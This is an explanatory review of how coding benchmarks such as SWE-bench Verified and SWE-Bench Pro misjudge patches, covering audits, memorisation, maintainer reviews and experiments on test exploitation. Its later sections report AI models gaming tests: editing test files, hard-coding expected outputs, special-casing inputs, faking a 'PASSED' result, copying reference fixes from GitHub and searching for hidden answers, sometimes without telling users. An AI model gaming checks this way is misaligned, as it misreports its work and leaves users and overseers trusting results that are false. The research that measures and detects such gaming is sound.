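SWE-bench's original tests probably reject some correct patches because developers wrote them with one particular fix in mind, and strengthened versions of the tests probably do too. A resolve rate can therefore understate a system's ability as well as overstate it.

### Unstated names and undescribed features

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tests that reject correct patches. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least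 six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints when it draws class diagrams. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports, but that name doesn't appear in the problem report. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run.

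In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests covered features that the task didn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three reported problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task based on it described only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had other flaws.

A patch that fails only because of a function's name still does everything the developers wanted. The SymPy patches did less than the developers' fix, so they are correct only when judged against the task description. That is the fairer standard for a system that was not given the other two reports.

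### Why a sample of failures can mislead

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. Tests that reject correct patches make a task harder to pass, so these tasks are more likely to end up in a sample of failures. Tasks with very weak tests are probably missing from the sample because o3 would pass them every time. The audit therefore can't measure how often tests accept incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues similarly note that only a representative sample could establish prevalence. They also cite an inspection of all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the problem reports lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or exact string.

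In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly failure and faulty tests are associated. They audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two language models judged every check in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. When either model suspected that a check was too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the problem report, then ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a fix.

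In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those a small model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The exact figures depend on the language models' judgments of which fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 suspect checks and agreed that 33 depended on information a solver didn't have. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the problem statement, the small model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, and on one task a single added sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

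Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong patches that passed the tests in tasks that had survived the audit. At least 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches broke something that had worked before. The share ranged from 19% to 36% depending on how often the model solved the task. Unlike false rejection, which in this collection was concentrated in the tasks that the model failed, false acceptance occurred at every level of difficulty.

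### Reference patches that models remember

A model can pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't state if it has memorised the developers' patch. As with Defects4J, a memorised fix is normally correct, so memorisation is a different problem from overfitting to tests. Wu and colleagues note that a new task can still have weak tests, and that a task with strong tests may have a solution that was in the training data.

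OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced a third fix from a short hint. These examples show that the models had memorised some solutions, but not how many.

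In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this was. They showed a model each problem description piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and people checked its answers for details it hadn't been given. Every model they tested recalled specific content from the patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the problem reports, reordered functions, rewrote code near the fault and changed names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Scores did not fall on tasks dating from after the models' release, which suggests that the disguised versions were not simply harder. Some of the drop may reflect the models' general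 familiarity with the original projects rather than memory of particular fixes, since a developer who knew Django well would also struggle if all its names changed.

Memorisation may matter less for newer models, since a strong model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identified tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. Excluding those tasks lowered the top ten systems' resolve rates by more than 20%, relative to their original rates, on tasks that take a developer one to four hours. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. According to a footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* (ddxgz), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 after the company excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation.

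If two models are equally good at fixing bugs, the one that remembers the names the developers chose will pass more of the overly strict tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It therefore passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed, either by remembering the missing details or by inferring them from the surrounding code.

### Problems with the recommended replacement

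In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The public part of this benchmark has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and its task descriptions include written requirements and the names of new interfaces. Top scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

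An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task and flagged 286 for review. Coding agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark).

This audit is more informative than the one in February because it screened every task and looked for weak tests as well as overly strict ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Neither figure measures how many passing patches are wrong. Nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks with weak tests.

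A system can still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every patch, no system could have scored above 70%. The leading system scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks, some perhaps because the tests were weak and others because it guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

In May 2026, Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. It took 30 random tasks from the benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches were correct. VentureBeat reports error rates of 8.5% and 24%, respectively, while Datacurve gives rounded figures of 8% and 25%.

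These appear to be percentages of all attempts, because VentureBeat gives the overall error rate as 32%, which is roughly their sum. If instead 8.5% of wrong patches had passed and 24% of correct patches had failed, the overall rate would lie between those two numbers. On this reading, the benchmark's tests understated the models' average success rate by 15.5 percentage points. The tests also passed many wrong patches. If half of the attempts passed, for example, 17% of the passing patches were wrong. These figures are rough because there were only 30 tasks and the judge was a language model.

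### How the two errors combine

Suppose a system produces a correct patch for a fraction s of the tasks. The tests accept a fraction a of its wrong patches and reject a fraction r of its correct ones. Its resolve rate is then

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a,

which differs from its true success rate by

(1 − s)a − sr.

The table assumes that a is 20% and r is 10%, and that the system submits one patch for each of 100 tasks.

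| True success rate | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Resolve rate | Error in the score | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 16 | 34% | +14 points | 47% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 55% | +5 points | 18% |
| 80% | 72 | 4 | 76% | −4 points | 5% |
| 95% | 85.5 | 1 | 86.5% | −8.5 points | 1% |

A weak system produces many wrong patches, so false acceptances outnumber false rejections and its score is too high. As the true success rate s rises, there are fewer wrong patches to accept and more correct ones to reject. The errors cancel when s equals a/(a + r), which is 67% here. The score then equals the true success rate, even though one in ten passing patches is wrong.

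In practice, a probably rises as systems improve, because a stronger system's wrong patches tend to be closer to correct ones. If every rejection by the SWE-ABS tests was justified, the original SWE-bench tests accepted about 6% of failed attempts by the nine weakest models in the minimal agent, but 37% of those by the ten leading agents. This increase explains why inflation was larger for stronger systems in those results, while in the table it shrinks as systems improve. With a at 37%, a system with a true success rate of 80% would have an overfitting share of 9% instead of 5%.

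### How SWE-Bench Pro was rebuilt

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. They list each of the 480 affected tasks under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Retired | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
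| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | correct patches fail |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | correct patches fail |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | incomplete patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | the task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to files that control grading, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests counted.

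Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that the project's audits had flagged. They added missing requirements to the instructions but did not change tests to match them. If a test was faulty, they generally retired the task. After each repair, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the tests.

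One task involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests required `Sample` for a folder called `Sample.app`, but the instructions didn't include the rule that the `.app` extension should be removed. Every system that attempted the original task failed it. After the engineers added the rule to the instructions, all five systems tested on the revised task passed. In a retired task, the tests barely checked a new cache, so a patch could pass even if its storage function did nothing and its retrieval function always reported failure.

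Dan and colleagues also hardened the verifier, the program that runs the tests and decides the grade:

- **Restoring test files.** The old verifier added the hidden tests to the agent's working copy of the project. If a correct patch had also changed one of the same files, the hidden tests could fail to install. This cost two models 44 runs. The new verifier restores those files first.
- **Reading results.** For 47 tasks, the program that read JavaScript test results had assigned some to the wrong file and lost some failures.
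- **Grading in a clean copy.** Agents used to be graded in the same environment they had worked in. A script could get full marks without editing the source code by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The new verifier applies only the agent's patch to a fresh copy.
- **Blocking access to the answer.** Agents can no longer use the internet or find the developers' fix in the project's stored history. One model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and only 237 of those successes held up with GitHub blocked.

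Some of these changes raise scores and others lower them. Dan and colleagues examined 27 instruction repairs, 18 of which were for tasks that every system had previously failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. A separate repair of the benchmark, which mainly blocked leaks, turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

On V2, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the lowest-scoring of the eleven systems 87.2%. On 51 tasks chosen for their difficulty, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. The increase from the earlier best of 80.3% doesn't measure the effect of the repairs, because the set of tasks and the rules changed too. Memorisation may also have raised the scores, since the fixes were public before the developers trained these models.

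A score of 99.4% is strong evidence that the tests now reject very few correct patches, but much weaker evidence that they catch wrong ones. Dan and colleagues confirmed that each task's reference patch passes its tests and an empty patch fails them, but the engineers wrote almost no new tests. A system that solved only 90% of the tasks correctly would also score 99.4% if the tests accepted 94% of its wrong patches.

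## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, read patches as well as testing them. They can reject a patch for a fault that no test covers, but they can also reject working code because it is clumsy or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in March that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. This does not mean that half of those patches are wrong.

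### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 only for a side check.

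The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each problem arose. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style. It told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to penalise a patch for not adding tests. Maintainers often saw several patches for the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

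### Human patches as a baseline

METR also submitted 47 of the reference patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which means many of the rejections must have been over minor problems. A maintainer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong.

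To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The two gaps and the baseline imply an average test score of about 58% and a merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

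The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The sample is consistent with a true baseline between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so that figure may reflect one person's standards.

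METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check, maintainers accepted a failing patch for only 1 of 27 tasks, and correcting for this rate made little difference. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many tasks with overly strict tests.

### Wrong code and badly written code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

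| Reason | What it covers | Is the patch overfitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | the patch doesn't solve the problem, or has bugs | yes |
| Breaks other code | the patch damages an unrelated part of the project | yes |
| Code quality | the code is verbose or ignores project standards | no |
| Other | no documented reason | unknown |

As a hypothetical example, if maintainers rejected 60 of 100 passing patches, 20 for faulty behaviour and 40 for code quality, the overfitting share would be 20%, not 60%. Dividing by the 68% baseline doesn't isolate overfitting, because that figure also combines every kind of rejection.

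The mix of reasons changed from model to model. The table below gives METR's description of the changes and each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed, on 95 tasks | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers | Change in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | |
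| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | many more accepted patches, but also more core-functionality rejections |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | few more accepted, but many results moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

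GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 but had half Opus 4's time horizon when maintainers judged the patches. METR singles out GPT-5's code quality as a weakness, so its low merge rate is poor evidence that it overfits more. METR also warns that the time horizons are rough, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that a meaningful share of the maintainers' rejections were for basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul observes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and the developer Andrei Maxim points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly avoids core-functionality failures. Both articles can be right if most of the functional errors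 came from earlier models.

When judging whether a patch worked, the maintainers may have missed faults that appear only when the code runs, because they had no automated checks to run and knew that each patch had passed tests. SWE-ABS, which assessed only behaviour, rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from the leading agents.

### Whether the gap is widening

Adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). That is compatible with the gap widening quickly or narrowing. By project, the gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but appeared to narrow for scikit-learn.

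Even if the gap between test scores and merge rates is really widening, stronger models' passing patches are not necessarily worse. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of the passing patches, merge rates would have risen by only about 16 points a year. So the share they accepted seems to have held steady or risen slightly. The gap in points grew because the models passed more tests, just as inflation can grow while the overfitting share falls.

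*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same merge rates, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its author fitted three statistical models to the data and tested each by leaving out one point at a time and predicting it from the rest. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and METR's gentle slope (0.0129).

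Five data points can't support that conclusion. Each merge rate comes from 95 tasks and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a flat line may predict best only because it fits the least noise. Merge rates can also hide functional progress. The rate barely moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, but many of Opus 4's rejected patches failed on code quality alone, whereas 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests.

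Code quality may improve more slowly than correctness. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with V3.2, on SWE-bench Lite. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks to Sonnet 4's 108, and V3.2 solved 133 to R1's 79. On the tasks that both models in a pair solved, code-analysis tools showed no consistent improvement in maintainability or security. These tools can't measure everything a maintainer cares about, so this doesn't contradict METR's finding that Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Opus 4.

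### One attempt, without feedback

METR does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one agent setup and one benchmark, whose problems were old, and maintainers may have recognised the human patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, is more than a year old.

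In an earlier, smaller study, METR (2025) had its own staff review 15 patches for much larger changes and estimate how long a person would need to make each one mergeable. The patches that passed the human-written tests were estimated to need 26 minutes on average, and none needed less than 15 minutes. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job.

More than 20 maintainers have since helped build FrontierCode, a benchmark based on this kind of judgement. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a patch passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in review. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark also measures code quality, so a patch can fail even if its code behaves correctly.

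### Why live projects reject agents' patches

In live projects, agents submit pull requests for current problems, automated checks run, and reviewers can ask for changes. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 such pull requests, including 84% of those for documentation but 64% of those for bug fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes from four agents, not counting OpenAI's Codex.

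Few of these rejections are known to involve wrong code. Both groups read a sample of rejected pull requests to find out why they were rejected. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, as did Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. All four studies use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests, mostly from 2025.

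| Study | Rejected agent pull requests read | Wrong, incomplete or breaking code | Failed builds or tests | No review or no clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues (bug fixes only) | 306 | 7% | 7% | 49% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 1% | no separate category | 69% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36%, including failed checks | included at left | 33% |

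Most of the remaining rejections had little to do with correctness. For example, another pull request had already solved the problem, or Devin had closed its own pull request after a week without activity. Peralta and colleagues' figure is higher partly because it includes failed checks and partly because it excludes pull requests that no person had commented on.

Patches that failed builds or tests don't count as overfitting. The faults in the third column are closer to overfitting, but the studies don't record whether those patches had passed every check. Nakashima and colleagues also read 109 rejected pull requests from human developers. One of these (0.9%) introduced bugs or broke compatibility, against six (1.1%) of the rejected pull requests from agents, too few for a comparison. Rejection records also omit overfitting patches that reviewers missed, because the projects merged them.

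### Faults that appear after merging

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether merged pull requests introduced faults that later pull requests repaired within 30 days. People labelled a sample of the candidate repairs, and a language model judged the rest. Of 4,505 merged pull requests from agents, 4.5% needed such a repair. Within the same projects and period, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

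Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines people wrote. Overall, developers changed agents' code about as often as people's code, so the difference was specific to bug fixes. Agents' code also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

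These studies provide evidence that more faults get through in agents' code than in human code, but neither measures what share of patches overfit. They count only faults that somebody found and fixed, and they include new features as well as repairs. Agents and people may also do different kinds of work in the same project.

A merge often involves no independent judgement. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 pull requests, mostly written with Claude Code, and found that authors had merged 95% of them themselves. Hua also studied a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export order cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance (95%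 interval −1.4 to +4.3), and made no measurable difference to how many were later reverted.

Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate had little room to improve. Hua suggests that the older model could already do the tasks people give to agents. If so, the result gives little evidence about which model overfits more on difficult repairs.

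## Experiments on whether more capable models exploit tests more

GenProg and Prophet could overfit only by accident, because neither had any description of what the program was supposed to do. A language model usually has one, so it can also overfit on purpose, writing code to pass a test even after detecting that the test contradicts the task.

The same patch, such as one that returns 2 only for −2, could come from a tool that had only the tests or from a model that had the definition of an absolute value and took a shortcut. Progress may affect these two kinds of overfitting differently. Prophet overfit less than SPR because it judged candidate patches better, but better judgement does not help if a model correctly judges that a test is wrong and passes it anyway.

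The exploitation rate is how often a model passes tests by means that violate the stated task. Results conflict on whether this rate rises with model capability, partly because the experiments don't all measure the same behaviour.

### Tasks that no correct patch can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made violations easy to count by giving models tests that contradict the task. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds another that contradicts it. For the absolute-value function, a one-off test might require the result at −2 to be 3, while a conflicting pair would require it to be both 2 and 3.

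The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any model that passed had therefore violated its instructions, so nobody had to judge the patches by hand.

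GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally had higher exploitation rates. Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 exploited the tests less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, close to GPT-5's 54%.

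Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others special-cased the tested inputs, changed how the program compared values, or made its output depend on earlier calls. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

Skill may explain part of the trend. A model that tries to exploit the tests and fails counts as honest in this experiment. To succeed, it also has to pass all the unaltered tests, which usually means fixing the original bug. Zhong and colleagues found that models exploited the altered tests more often on tasks that were easier in their original form. A weak model may therefore have a low exploitation rate because it can't pass the unaltered tests.

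### Instructions, access to tests and permission to stop

Small changes to the set-up had large effects, as these results for the conflicting tasks show:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Exploitation rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
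| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The option to stop made much less difference to Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only helped more with that model, because it had mostly been editing them, but read-only tests did not prevent special-casing. Hiding the tests cut exploitation to almost zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

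Because SWE-bench normally hides its grading tests, most of the wrong patches that SWE-ABS and similar audits found probably come from oversights, such as the missing string conversion in Django. GPT-5's 76% does not measure how many of its ordinary SWE-bench patches are wrong.

### Whether models recognise the conflict

A model might pass a contradictory test because it misunderstood the task. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, checked for this by examining the written reasoning of current models. They created 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognise palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject a palindrome containing commas. Ozer and Nti instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and also told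 them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

| Model | Violations in 120 runs | Violations that the model clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |

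Two language-model judges agreed that the model's reasoning had recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 violations (97%), so very few were oversights. In 161 cases the model described its own approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating.

The models had knowingly chosen the tests over the specification, but their instructions named both goals without ranking them. Kimi K3 also usually told the user what it had done, which is much less harmful than concealing it. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority and allowed the model to report the conflict, none of the seven models broke the rule in 280 runs.

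The researchers also pressured the models by telling them they had repeatedly failed or by threatening to shut them down. The overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a later exploratory analysis of GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek, repeated failure raised the exploitation rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat had no effect.

Telling agents that code passing the visible tests will be accepted can also make them break the rule more often. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents broke it in 30 of 68 cases when told this, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not. Claude Opus 5.5 again followed the rule in every case. But the Claude 5.5 models did not have a clean record on every set of impossible tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the altered LiveCodeBench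 tasks, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

### Large programs that a correct solution can pass

More capable models can do better on solvable tasks without exploiting the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs from specifications. The researchers' own versions ranged from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. As in the experiments on student programs, the agents could see one set of tests but not a second, held-out set. Each visible test checked a single feature, and the held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test did both in one query.

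The measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. It counts tests rather than patches, so it doesn't give the share of patches that overfit. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the held-out ones, so their gap was smaller. Even the strongest models still had a gap. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that is only a rough guide to programming skill.

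Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though individual results varied widely.

*SpecBench* calls the entire gap "reward hacking", a common name for gaming a measure of success. But Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't use columns from joined tables. These failures are accidental overfitting, and the result for stronger models mainly shows that they make fewer such mistakes.

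There was at least one flagrant exception, in which an agent that had to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

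More complete visible tests did not always help. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. The added tests were not enough when an agent lacked the skill to make the features work together.

### Contest problems with clear and ambiguous tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) separated deliberate exploits from honest failures more directly. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with test files the agents could read and edit. Held-out tests, checks for edited files and language-model judges flagged suspicious solutions, which a person then reviewed.

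Most of the problems were solvable. Nine were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors. In the table, "exploit" means hard-coding test answers or tampering with the tests, and "partial shortcut" means a method that works on many inputs but does not solve the whole problem.

| Agent | Exploits on 145 clear problems | Exploits on 9 ambiguous problems | Partial shortcuts on clear problems |
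|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Exploits were rare on clear problems but common on ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, and some of the nine were almost impossible to pass honestly because the tests arbitrarily accepted only one of several valid answers. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one.

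They also compared ten models using the same basic agent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high exploitation rate on the clear problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones had lower rates. Across all developers, the rate showed no significant trend over time.

The partial shortcuts fall between oversight and deliberate deception, because an agent may knowingly submit an incomplete method as its best effort. Three of Claude's partial shortcuts passed both the visible and the held-out tests, so a benchmark that used only tests would have counted them as correct.

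### Attempts to find an existing answer

A model can also avoid solving a task by looking for someone else's solution. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The models could read the code but not change it. Gui blocked internet access and removed the developers' later fixes, so the models could search for an existing fix but not find one.

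Nearly every model searched for the fix or the hidden tests in places the task gave it no reason to look. More models tended to do this on harder tasks, and none did on two of the simplest, which were correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison and found only one suspicious action, which Gui considers a normal part of fixing a build problem. The experiment included no GPT models.

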